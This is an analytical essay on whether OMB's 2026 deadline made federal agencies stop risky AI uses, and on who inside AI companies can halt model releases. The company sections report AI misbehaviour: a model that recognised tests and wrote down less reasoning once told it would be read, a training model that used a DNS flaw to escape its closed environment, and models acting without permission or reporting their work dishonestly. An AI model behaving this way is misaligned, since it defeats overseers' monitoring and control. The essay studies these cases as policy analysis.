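OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21, 2025) gave federal agencies until 3 April 2026 to meet a list of minimum practices for their riskiest existing uses of AI. Agencies had to "safely discontinue" any use that did not comply by then, which is a stronger penalty than OMB's AI buying rules carry. They also had to publish inventories of their AI, so outsiders could see some of what happened at the deadline.

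### The checklist and its stop rule

The practices apply to "high-impact AI", whose output serves as a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect. That effect may be on people's rights or privacy, their access to jobs, housing, credit or government services, their health and safety, or critical infrastructure and strategic assets. OMB presumes that 15 kinds of use are high-impact, including medical diagnosis, hiring and decisions about benefits. If the benefits agency in the earlier sections were a federal one, its agent would be presumed to be high-impact.

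| Minimum practice | What the agency must do | What OMB leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | Run tests that reflect real-world results, and plan how to reduce the risks | The result that counts as a failure |
| Impact assessment | Record the purpose, benefits, data, costs and effects on rights; get a review from a colleague who did not help develop the system; have the person accepting the risk sign | What happens if the reviewer objects |
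| Monitoring | Look for harmful effects and for changes in the system or its use | How often, and what is "feasible" |
| Training | Teach operators to interpret the output of their particular system | How often |
| Human oversight | Provide suitable oversight, and a fail-safe against significant harm | When a fail-safe is "practicable" |
| Appeals | Give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal | When this is "appropriate" |
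| Feedback | Let users and the public comment, and use what they say | When this is "appropriate" |

Most of these items are deliverables without criteria. An agency must test a diagnostic tool, but OMB does not say how many tumours the tool may miss. The memo orders agencies to stop using AI if they can't properly reduce its risks, but each agency decides for itself whether it can. OMB also encourages agencies to let the officials accountable for a programme's results accept the risk. These officials know the work well, but a stop may disrupt their own plans, which is the conflict that the third authority test is meant to detect.

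The memo is stricter about missing evidence, since an agency that can't document the practices has to stop using the system. But it sets no penalty for an agency that keeps using the system anyway, and it creates no rights that the public could enforce. OMB can demand the records, but in the same memo it tells agencies to be "forward-leaning and pro-innovation", so it is checking compliance while also pressing for faster adoption.

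Intelligence agencies do not have to follow the practices, and the memo does not cover AI in national security systems. Pilots are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and have certification from the agency's chief AI officer, a senior official every agency must appoint. The agency should still apply the practices to a pilot and let people opt out where possible.

Agencies had plenty of warning. The memo merged two risk categories from the Biden administration and kept many of the earlier requirements, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a technology policy non-profit, notes that agencies had been preparing for such practices since March 2024.

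### What agencies did when the date came

For FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, reporters asked 28 agencies how they had complied. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) had done the most. It completed nine compliance fields for each of its 90 deployed high-impact uses, which include tools that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams. It took four others, about 4% of the combined 94, out of deployment by retiring them or moving them back to an earlier stage.

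Those four are the best evidence that the deadline stopped any use of AI, but agencies also drop tools for ordinary reasons. According to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, agencies had already retired about 9% of the uses in the 2025 inventory.

The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that did not meet the requirements. Its new inventory lists one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information from records. The previous inventory did not give risk levels, so an outsider can't easily tell how many risky uses the department stopped, or whether it had any besides this tool.

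NASA said it had removed non-compliant uses and that its one high-impact use had proper guardrails. But its own inventory showed that monitoring protocols were still in progress and that nobody had completed the independent review. If the system was in live use, the memo required NASA to stop using it.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) is a clearer case, because its one high-impact use was certainly deployed and had not met all the requirements. The agency said it was working to apply the practices. It treated the deadline as a target, and the stop rule had no visible effect.

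The State Department retired one high-impact use, a pilot, and published nothing about appeals for the other two. The memo requires appeals only where appropriate, so this omission may or may not be a breach. The General Services Administration said it had not needed to terminate any uses, but its inventory does not sort them by risk, so outsiders cannot check this claim.

The Departments of Transportation, Commerce, Justice, Health and Human Services, and Homeland Security (DHS) had neither replied to FedScoop nor published an update. DHS had been in a partial shutdown for more than 50 days, but Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, did not accept that as an excuse because everyone had known the deadline. DOT (2026), the Transportation Department's AI policy from July, gives its offices up to six months to list AI activities that began before the policy did. That suggests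 the department's list was still incomplete three months after the deadline for testing what was on it.

DHS updated its inventory in July. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* reports that the department had more than 50 high-impact uses at various stages and had retired some important ones. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) retired a résumé-screening tool and its "Hurricane Score", which since 2019 had rated how likely non-citizens were to abscond while officials processed their cases. The memo may have contributed to these decisions, but Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings guessed that the score had not helped ICE as intended.

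Other changes in the DHS inventory are harder to defend. ICE moved a system that captures and analyses licence plates back to "pilot", although it had been operational since September 2025, and deleted the fields about its safeguards, which had read "in progress". The pilot label exempts the system from the practices if its use is limited, but the inventory includes no reason for the change. ICE also disclosed that a translation tool for immigration interviews had been in use since June 2025, although the previous inventory had listed it as not yet deployed. Anyone who relied on that inventory in April would have thought the tool was not in use, and so did not need switching off.

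### How much AI the rule reached

GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) puts the government-wide total at 3,611 uses, excluding the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. Agencies called 445 of them (12.3%) high-impact, including 215 at VA.

The growth since 2024 is less certain. GovExec reports a 105% increase, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports 69%. Part of the rise comes from better reporting, particularly at NASA, which went from 18 reported uses to 425 after it began including research projects.

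More worryingly, Brookings found that over 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information about risk. Agencies started publishing these inventories in January, so the figure may not reflect fixes they made around the deadline. But it does show that most agencies still had a lot to do in the final months, which makes it less likely that every field completed in April came from long and careful testing.

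### Leaving the high-impact category

An agency can also avoid the checklist by deciding that a use is not high-impact. If OMB presumes the use is high-impact, an official must explain the decision in writing to the chief AI officer, and the agency must publish a summary of its reasons. The 2025 inventory lists 110 uses labeled "presumed high-impact but determined not", about one for every four that agencies called high-impact.

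Some of these decisions are reasonable. Around the deadline, the Department of Energy removed the high-impact label from two versions of Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, at one of its laboratories. An assistant that drafts emails probably shouldn't need an appeals process. But Customs and Border Protection gave no justification for downgrading a mobile identity tool for travellers, and it erased the safeguard information it had published. Tom Bowman of CDT called this possibly the most troubling entry in the DHS inventory, because the agency had done the safeguard work and then deleted the evidence of it.

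Most of the argument is about the words "principal basis". Brookings matched AI uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories and found 32 that had lost their risk label, including nine in law enforcement at the Justice Department. For more than half, the agency's reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Wirtschafter considers the definition extremely narrow. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, would instead ask whether AI is part of the decision-making process, which is much easier to determine.

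In August, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, defended a narrower reading. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026), OPM argues that AI output is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the result. Under this reading, AI can screen résumés, recommend rejections and rank candidates without being high-impact. OPM says these are its own views, developed in consultation with OMB, and that agencies remain responsible for each decision.

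OPM's reason is that hiring takes too long. In *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, Starr, OPM's chief information officer, writes that federal hiring takes 87 days on average, against a target of 80, and that agencies had been "overly cautious" in treating any AI in hiring as high-impact. Starr adds that an HR employee who tries something new risks being accused of misusing AI, while other people benefit from the faster process. Delay can lose good applicants, who may take other jobs while they wait.

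The memo has more safeguards than its critics' summaries might suggest. Even if a human signs off, a use becomes high-impact when officials in practice ratify the AI's output without checking the record, or when AI alone produces a score that nobody can trace to the applicant's answers. Agencies must also verify that AI-assisted steps apply veterans' preference correctly and are accessible to people with disabilities.

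In *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (Alder, 2026), Anex-Ries said the guidance was generally a positive step because it gave agencies clear instructions. But he objected that a tool that assesses and recommends candidates would be exempt from the minimum practices, even though it will probably have a large influence on who gets the job.

He has the stronger case, because the more independently an official reviews applications, the less time the AI saves. Suppose a job attracts 300 applicants and an official needs ten minutes to read each application, or 50 hours in all. Checking only the lines that the AI highlights, at two minutes per application, would take ten hours. But the official would then miss anything the AI failed to highlight, so the AI's highlighting would in effect determine what counts. OPM says the official must consider the whole package,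 which would use up most of the 40 hours saved.

An agency can measure whether officials review applications independently by planting errors in the AI summaries, as with the caseworkers' drafts. Catching 95 of 100 faulty summaries would support OPM's argument, while catching only 30 would mean that the AI is the basis for most of the decisions, regardless of what officials record in the file. OPM asks for enough sampling and quality assurance to justify officials' reliance on the AI, but sets no figure. Once an agency decides that a tool is not high-impact, OMB no longer requires the testing and monitoring that would show whether that decision was wrong.

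### Waivers, and the new Homeland Security clause

An agency that accepts the high-impact label can ask for a waiver. OMB lets the chief AI officer waive a practice if a written risk assessment finds that following it would increase the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer can't delegate this decision.

FedScoop's April inquiry found almost no waivers. In the one it describes, the Department of Energy waived the independent review for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The department had already classed the tool as not high-impact, so the tool didn't need the waiver. Waivers may be rare because agencies could meet the practices without them, but other ways to avoid the practices also take less work than a waiver.

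| Way out | Who decides | What the agency must record | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide that a presumed high-impact use isn't one | An official, who notifies the chief AI officer | Written reasons and a public summary | No set date, though the chief AI officer can reverse it |
| Run the use as a pilot | Chief AI officer | A certificate, tracked centrally | After a "limited" period of unstated length |
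| OMB waiver | Chief AI officer, in person | A risk assessment, a report to OMB within 30 days and a public summary | The officer must renew it every year |
| DHS waiver, for the department's own rules | DHS chief AI officer | Technical and operational reasons | No expiry date |

The DHS waiver comes from a revised directive that took effect in September 2026. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* quotes the clause, which lets the chief AI officer waive "any requirement of this Directive and implementing policy, including prohibited uses". The officer must coordinate with other officials and document the reasons, and a waiver can't override the law, regulations or government-wide policy. OMB's minimum practices are government-wide policy, so DHS still needs an OMB waiver to skip one of them.

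The clause matters most where the department's own rules are stricter than the law. FedScoop's *New DHS AI directive sets prohibited uses, expands acquisition governance* lists the prohibitions from January 2025, which include relying on AI as the sole basis for law enforcement actions or for denying benefits, as well as "unlawful or improper" profiling and large-scale surveillance. Although a waiver could not make unlawful surveillance lawful, it could permit lawful surveillance that the department would otherwise consider improper.

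The Homeland Security directive lets the department's chief AI officer make exceptions to its prohibitions and, in the same section, retire AI uses that break the rules. Exceptions can serve the directive's stated purpose of advancing AI innovation and governance while managing risks to safety and rights, since nobody can foresee every emergency when writing a prohibition. But Bowman says in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) that the officer can lift a prohibition without independent review from the privacy or civil rights offices, notice to Congress or the public, or an expiry date. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, expects any competent officer to be able to come up with a justification for doing so.

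Wilkinson connects the clause to a $125 million contract that ICE awarded in September for services that could monitor a million people. ICE replied that it would assess any AI used under the contract for consistency with the directive, but this is less reassuring because the directive allows its own prohibitions to be waived. As of late October, there were no reports that DHS had used the clause, but critics object to the power itself. The department could address much of their objection by copying OMB's conditions, so that each waiver expired after a year unless renewed and the public could read the reasons for it.

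A less noticeable change in the same directive may affect more systems. According to MeriTalk, the old version required human oversight whenever DHS used AI for significant or final decisions, while the new one requires it only for high-impact uses. Under OPM's reasoning, a hiring tool could avoid the high-impact label because an official reviews its work, and DHS's directive would then no longer require that review. If the review stopped, someone would have to notice before the tool was classed as high-impact again under OPM's memo.

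### What a completed field can prove

The inventories show whether an agency filled in the field about its tests, but little about how good the tests were. Suppose half of all systems had good tests, and agencies filled in the field for all of those systems and for 80% of the badly tested ones. A completed field would then raise the chance that a system's tests were good from 50% to only 56%, while a blank field would show that they were bad.

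These invented figures illustrate why the gaps are the most informative part of the record, and what the public lost when DHS deleted fields that read "in progress". Admitting a gap invites criticism, as NASA and EPA found, but writing "completed" after a poor test does not.

Earlier audits give further reason for caution. GAO, the audit office that works for Congress, examined 20 agencies' inventories for the 2022 financial year and found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15. MeriTalk reports that a March 2026 GAO review, which drew on a panel of experts, found that OMB's guidance did not fully address the main privacy risks, such as AI revealing personal information from its data. GAO recommended that OMB give examples of known risks, measures for privacy effects, and advice on auditing models that contain sensitive information. The review did not check whether agencies complied in April,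 but its findings mean that an agency could follow OMB's instructions carefully and still not know which privacy risks to test for.

The evidence suggests that the deadline led agencies to disclose more about their safeguards and probably contributed to the removal of a few systems. But it did not reliably make agencies stop using AI when evidence was missing, as the memo required, and the other exits were easier to use than the waiver that OMB designed for hard cases. The inventories don't show whether the 90 systems at VA are safe.

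OMB could make the fields more useful by requiring four facts for each test: the number of cases, the pass mark, the date the agency set that mark, and the result. A reader could then see whether a tool for reviewing breast exams had missed one cancer in 20 or one in 200. For tests that agencies can't publish, an inspector general, a department's internal watchdog, could read a random sample of the records. If ten of VA's 90 systems had worthless tests, a random sample of 20 systems would have a 93% chance of including at least one.

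## Who inside an AI company can stop a release?

Unlike federal agencies, which had to follow a White House rule, an AI company writes its own rules, runs most of the tests, and decides whether its own product has passed. People inside these companies still stopped several models and training runs in 2026, even though this put their employers at some disadvantage. Outsiders can't easily tell whether they would do it again if a rival were about to overtake their company.

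### From a capability threshold to a decision

Company safety frameworks consist mainly of what Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) calls if-then commitments. If a model has a certain capability, the company must have certain safeguards in place, and it delays deployment or development until it does. For example, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the company would have to make sure that ordinary users had no easy way to get that guidance. People can agree on what the company should do in that case even if they disagree about how soon such a model will arrive.

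OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* turns this idea into four steps.

1. OpenAI tests the model against two thresholds. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and one at the Critical level could open up new routes.
2. The level determines when safeguards are due. A High model needs them before deployment, while a Critical one needs them already during development.
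3. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders from different departments, recommends which safeguards to require.
4. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision.

Safeguards pass if they "sufficiently minimize" the risk. That phrase leaves a lot to judgement, so the people in the last two steps matter as much as the thresholds.

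The thresholds also cover only some risks. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists three tracked areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A tracked risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. OpenAI put sandbagging (deliberately underperforming) and undermining safeguards in a separate research category because they did not yet meet these criteria. Not setting a threshold for something nobody can measure is reasonable, but it means a model could be good at evading its controls without reaching any level that requires OpenAI to hold it back.

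### Who has the last word?

The table compares OpenAI's April 2025 text, version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (February 2026), and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework as it stood in 2025. However, the entry on who decides at Anthropic comes from the 2025 version of its policy.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Leadership, on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Internal governance councils |
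| Who can overrule them | The board's safety committee, which can delay a release | The board, through its general powers | Google's management, through its general powers |
| What happens if safeguards are missing | No deployment at High; at Critical, development needs safeguards too | Anthropic delays while it has a significant lead over competitors | The response plan may put deployment or development on hold |
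| Whether a competitor's release relaxes the rule | OpenAI may adjust its requirements | Without a significant lead, the duty to delay lapses | Adoption of the framework may depend on what other companies do |

In all three companies, the people who decide on releases also run the business or report to those who do. They would do badly on the third authority test, which is whether someone can stop a release without being responsible for its date. OpenAI's board committee comes closest to passing. The company said in 2024 that the committee could delay a release until OpenAI had addressed safety concerns. But a committee that meets occasionally depends on staff to tell it about those concerns. It also might not use its power to stop a release, just as the officials who approved Challenger's launch did not use theirs.

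The last row of the table means one careless company could weaken several gates. The Decoder reports that OpenAI reserves the option to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's conditions for doing so include a public announcement and safeguards that remain stricter than the rival's. But the option would come up often if, for example, five rivals each had an independent 10% chance of such a release in a given year. The chance of at least one would then be 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

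The exception makes some sense for misuse. If criminals can already get help with a cyberattack from a rival's model, withholding OpenAI's model protects fewer people. But a rival's release doesn't make OpenAI's model any less likely to break out of its test environment, so the exception makes no sense for a model that might act against its own developer. A better rule would relax only the safeguards against misuse.

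### What OpenAI stopped in 2026, and what it released

On 7 August, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra, an unreleased model, because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the work was still on hold 11 days later, pending a move to a setup that met stricter security requirements. OpenAI treated missing evidence as a reason to stop, as the second authority test requires.

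OpenAI had also paused two weeks of reinforcement learning to prepare models for deployment and was holding back its largest planned training run, according to The Free Press Journal. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice-president of research and safety, says in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* that researchers could not continue until their runs met the requirements, however long that took. This rule is better than a pause with a fixed end date because researchers who want to get back to work have to fix the problem first.

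OpenAI announced at the same time that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, much of which dates from 2023. Outsiders should be suspicious when a company changes its criteria just as a model reaches them. The changes OpenAI described were stricter, with more monitoring and earlier safeguards, and stricter criteria are not a concern. But eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) notes that OpenAI was rewriting the whole framework, and a long revision can loosen one condition even if it tightens many others.

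In early September OpenAI began to release Astra, with its most powerful cyber functions restricted to a small group. According to *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026), safety testers had found that Astra could tell about half the time that it was in a test, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning after someone told it that the reasoning would be read. OpenAI released Astra even though the testers had told the company they could not determine whether it was safe.

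A similar doubt had stopped work on Astra in August, but that one was about cyber capability, for which OpenAI had a threshold. This time the doubt was about whether Astra behaved well only under observation. OpenAI's framework had no threshold for that, and the release went ahead. The restrictions on cyber functions limited what customers could do with the model, but did much less to limit what Astra might do by itself in the middle of a task. In fairness to OpenAI, failing to establish that a model is safe does not show that it is dangerous, and a company that demanded proof of good behaviour might never release anything.

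The next stop came within three weeks. On 20 September, a model in training used a faulty setting in DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, to get limited internet access from a closed environment. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, IT之家 reports. It then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Astra had been less honest than its predecessor about its work and more willing to go ahead without permission.

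The GPT-6.1 decision is the best evidence that people at OpenAI can stop a release. The model had a planned release date and presumably customers waiting, but OpenAI held it back because it was poorly aligned, not because it had a dangerous capability that OpenAI could have restricted. The decision may not be final, since OpenAI wrote in November that it holds back models like GPT-6.1 Astra when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

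### Reviews between research, internal use and release

The same post, from 18 November, describes how OpenAI uses different protections during research, internal deployment and release to outside customers. During research, the company is least sure of a model's alignment, so it relies mainly on containment and monitoring. Frontier models train without live internet access, and OpenAI tests whether the closed environment holds by having its strongest models try to escape. During internal deployment, employees may give a model access to the internet, Slack, code and the company's own infrastructure, so OpenAI has to rely more on alignment and limits on the system.

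A model has to pass a safety review before it can advance to the next stage. Each review should require different evidence from the last, because a clean record in a closed environment shows little about how a model will behave once it can read employees' messages.

OpenAI is less definite about who checks the reviewers. Its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board committee. If a model moved into internal use without the group seeing the file, the missing record would not show that anyone had broken a rule, because the wording is "may" rather than "must". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also uses "may" for timing, with risk assessment that "may take place" throughout a model's lifecycle.

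This wording has a practical reason, since a company that trains many versions of a model can't ask its senior people to read about every one. OpenAI could address this by listing a few cases that must go to the group, such as the first internal use of a new frontier model, a new kind of access, or any failed test, and leaving the rest optional.

Under OpenAI's safety-case guidelines, the head of safety can veto a training run. Oddly, under the Preparedness Framework, the safety group can only make recommendations about deployment, and leadership can reject them. Formal powers may not be enough to stop a release anyway. California's attorney general has sued OpenAI over what he calls an internal culture that puts growth and speed before safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If he is right, reviewers with a veto might hesitate to use it.

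### Anthropic gave up its promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, sorted models into safety levels, with stricter requirements at higher levels. The policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, said this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment. Anthropic now promises to implement safeguards, publish safety evaluations and explain how it is handling risks. It still expects to delay development if it cannot make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it is ahead of its competitors.

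Anthropic's reason was that a pause by one company achieves little if the others carry on. If the most careful company stops alone, the most advanced models will soon come from less careful ones. But every company can make the same argument about the others, and then none of them stops. The condition about a lead may also rarely apply. Mathur points out in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that leading US companies are often only a few months apart. Anthropic decides for itself whether such a lead is significant.

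Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for AI regulation, blames the companies for the race they cite. He told Axios, according to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*, that they held up regulation for years and that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. Anthropic did support some regulation, so the criticism fits it less well than some of its rivals. Tegmark's remedy would still address Anthropic's argument, because a law that stopped every company would prevent any of them from racing ahead.

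Anthropic had changed a commitment before. In 2023 it promised to define its fourth safety level by the time a model reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that in May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with level-three protections without having fully kept that promise. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated, that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked, and that its current policy contained capability thresholds for level four. That policy lacked the detailed "warning sign evaluations" originally promised. A marked-up document on Anthropic's website discussed the change, but the main list of revisions did not mention it, so a reader would have had to compare the versions to notice that a condition had been removed.

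### Stopping without a promise

Anthropic has still stopped or delayed work several times since it gave up the pledge. Fortune (2026) reports that it paused training of unreleased models for several weeks in the summer, after two incidents that included unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5 during a government cybersecurity test. In November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it would start training its next frontier model in January, at least six weeks late. CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that no incident prompted this delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if safety and security had not improved enough by January. Anthropic also postponed the general release of some advanced models that had not met its standards, and limited the internal use of one while testing continued, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones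 next AI model release to focus on safety work*.

A company can therefore stop work without having promised to, but it is hard to check that it did. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. Anthropic also kept releasing models. It released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei first called for slower progress, and two more models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

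The same critic gives a good reason to believe the delay was real. Anthropic had already disclosed it in October, in the document it filed before selling shares, where a false statement carries legal risk. A safety decision disclosed in such a filing deserves more trust than one that appears only in a blog post. Other companies could adopt this practice and list each refusal and waiver in a document they would be punished for falsifying.

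Approvals are no easier to check. Anthropic publishes model cards and risk reports that run to hundreds of pages, but readers still rely heavily on these documents to learn why it judged a model such as Opus 5.5 ready. In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Ball (2026) quotes Amodei's admission in September that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Amodei used this to argue for letting outside evaluators work inside the company, a proposal the next section examines.

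Amodei (2026) thinks voluntary restraint can spread. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies take more interest in the practice. This could plausibly be how a gate at one company leads to gates at others, though the account comes from the person who benefits most from believing it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi replies that Anthropic also encourages others to race towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). He considers its best practices badly inadequate for that, so spreading them would gain little.

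### What does a refusal prove?

A company's refusal to release a model is good evidence of a working gate only if the company would probably have released the model without one. thezvi notes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company, and at other times circumstances leave it little choice. OpenAI may also have had little choice with GPT-6.1 Astra, because after a summer of rogue agents, a model that ignored its permissions might have driven customers away and attracted more lawsuits.

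Suppose a company with a working gate would shelve such a model 90% of the time, and a company that cared only about its reputation would shelve it 45% of the time. An observer who began with even odds between the two, then saw the model shelved, should be 67% confident that the gate works. If the second company would shelve the model only 10% of the time, the observer should be 90% confident. A refusal is therefore the strongest evidence of a working gate when the model would have sold well and outsiders would never have learned of the problem, but outsiders are also least likely to hear about the refusal in those cases.

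The power to rewrite the criteria weakens the evidence further. A company that blocks a model in October can change the rule in November and release the same model in December. It would help if each model had to meet the version of the framework in force when its training began, plus any stricter conditions the company added later. The company could still improve its rules, but it couldn't loosen them for a model whose results it had already seen. If a condition turned out to be mistaken, the company could use a written waiver, which would at least let outsiders see that something had changed.

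A company can also weaken a gate without changing its published criteria. *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (Chivers, 2025) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut safety testing time from months to days. Some of that reduction may have been harmless, because automated tests can be faster without being worse. But cutting an agent's test from 3,000 runs to 300, as in the benefits agency's example, would let far more bad agents pass under the same criteria.

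### Why gates are moving inside the company

For years, most testing took place shortly before public release. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, argues in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that this is too late for powerful systems. It points out that employees could misuse an unreleased model, the model could misbehave inside the company, and thieves could steal its weights. The Hugging Face attack a year and a half later supported this argument, because the agents responsible were in an internal test.

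A gate at public release may make things worse if it is the only one. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against delaying release unless the company also delays development and internal deployment. Its examples include Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had kept from the public for more than four months when the post appeared. During such a delay, a company can keep using its best model to build a better one. The public, and anyone who might object, would then judge AI by products months behind what the company has. The delay still serves its purpose of preventing misuse by customers, so the warning is a reason to keep the release gate and add earlier ones.

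Anthropic's new waiting period is a small gate of this kind. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable, so staff have time to examine it first.

It costs less time than it seems to. If the new model makes research *s* times as fast as before, two weeks without it delay the successor by

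14 × (1 − 1/*s*) days

because the research continues at the old speed in the meantime. If the model makes research 50% faster, the delay is less than five days, and if it makes research three times as fast, the delay is just over nine. The wait therefore costs most when the model speeds up research most, which is when people have the strongest reason to look at it first. But it can never cost more than 14 days, and serious problems may take longer than that to find. Amodei has proposed an initial wait of 60 to 90 days for the whole industry. At 50% faster research, that would mean a delay of 20 to 30 days.

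Tech Trenches identifies the rule's exemption for alignment, security and safety research as a weakness. A better method for training a model to follow instructions could count as safety work and also make the model more useful. Anthropic decides which projects are exempt, so the fourth authority test, on who controls the scope of a gate, applies here much as it did to Boeing. The company could publish how many projects used the exemption and let someone outside the project teams review a sample.

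### A fixed testing period

In November 2026, Anna Wang proposed a gate that would be harder to shorten, a fixed testing period that begins when a company files a model's hash with an auditor. A hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. Any change to the file will almost certainly change the hash, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash. A company could therefore prove which model it had submitted, and when, without giving away its weights.

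The advantage is that a manager under pressure could no longer squeeze the tests into the days left before a launch. External testers have had anything from no access before release to more than 20 working days. miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, found that METR had four weeks of access before the release of GPT-5 in August 2025 and actively tested the model for three of them. That was apparently the longest documented period among recent models at the time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations of the most serious risks.

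The main cost is delay, which grows with every correction. Suppose the period is 28 days, a changed model has a new hash and starts again, and each version has a 30% chance of needing a change that testers discover only at the end. The expected testing time is then

28 / (1 − 0.3) = 40 days

plus the time for repairs. With a 50% chance of a change, it is 56 days. Anthropic's releases of 22 September and 9 November were 48 days apart, so a company that releases models at that pace would notice the difference. Its staff would also have to support the testers for longer.

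Restarting the clock after a repair discourages companies from fixing small flaws. A company that finds one on day 25 can fix it and wait another four weeks, or leave it in and release on time. The rule should allow urgent repairs with a shorter test of whatever the repair could affect. Companies might also file ten candidate models at once to start ten clocks, then release the best one. The auditor could prevent this by charging for each filing or limiting how many are open at a time.

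The hash identifies the model but not its tools, permissions or instructions, which can matter just as much. If the model runs on the company's own servers, someone would have to check there that the model in use matches the one on file. A waiting period is a gate only if the company must also meet a condition before release. If the company may release the model on day 29 whatever the testers found, it has only promised to wait. Unless the period starts before internal deployment, it protects the public more than it protects the company's own staff and systems.

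### Shared thresholds across companies

If only one company observed a fixed period, it would fall behind its rivals, which is why OpenAI wants common rules. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, propose limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, which could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. They also propose that companies show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI complains that it makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other companies have comparable standards, and gives its September pause as an example of a decision that hurt it competitively.

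The proposal would remove much of the reason for the exceptions in the table above, because if every leading company had to stop at the same threshold, none would need a clause for when a competitor didn't. OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on monitorability, because models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) traces the idea to an essay eight days earlier by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who called on developers to agree on what monitoring improvements each threshold would require.

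To decide when a model has reached a threshold, OpenAI favours perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For a text of *N* tokens (the words or pieces of words that a model processes), it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log *P*(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens))

A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. A lower figure is better. Perplexity is hard to fake by training a model for a particular exam, as long as the text is new to the model. It tends to improve steadily as developers train larger models.

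Comparisons between companies are harder, as Pachocki concedes, partly because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models assign the same probability to a passage, but one divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 800. If the first model's perplexity is 8, the second's is 8^(1000/800), or about 13.5. The companies could correct for this by measuring uncertainty per character on the same secret text.

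A second problem, which is harder to correct, is that perplexity misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning, as Pachocki also acknowledges in InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which draws on reporting by TechCrunch. Reinforcement learning could make a model far better at breaking into computers without changing its perplexity. A company could therefore stay below the threshold and still build a dangerous model. The "other evaluations" would have to catch this, so the companies need to agree on those as well, and on whether one bad result is enough to stop a model whose perplexity is below the limit.

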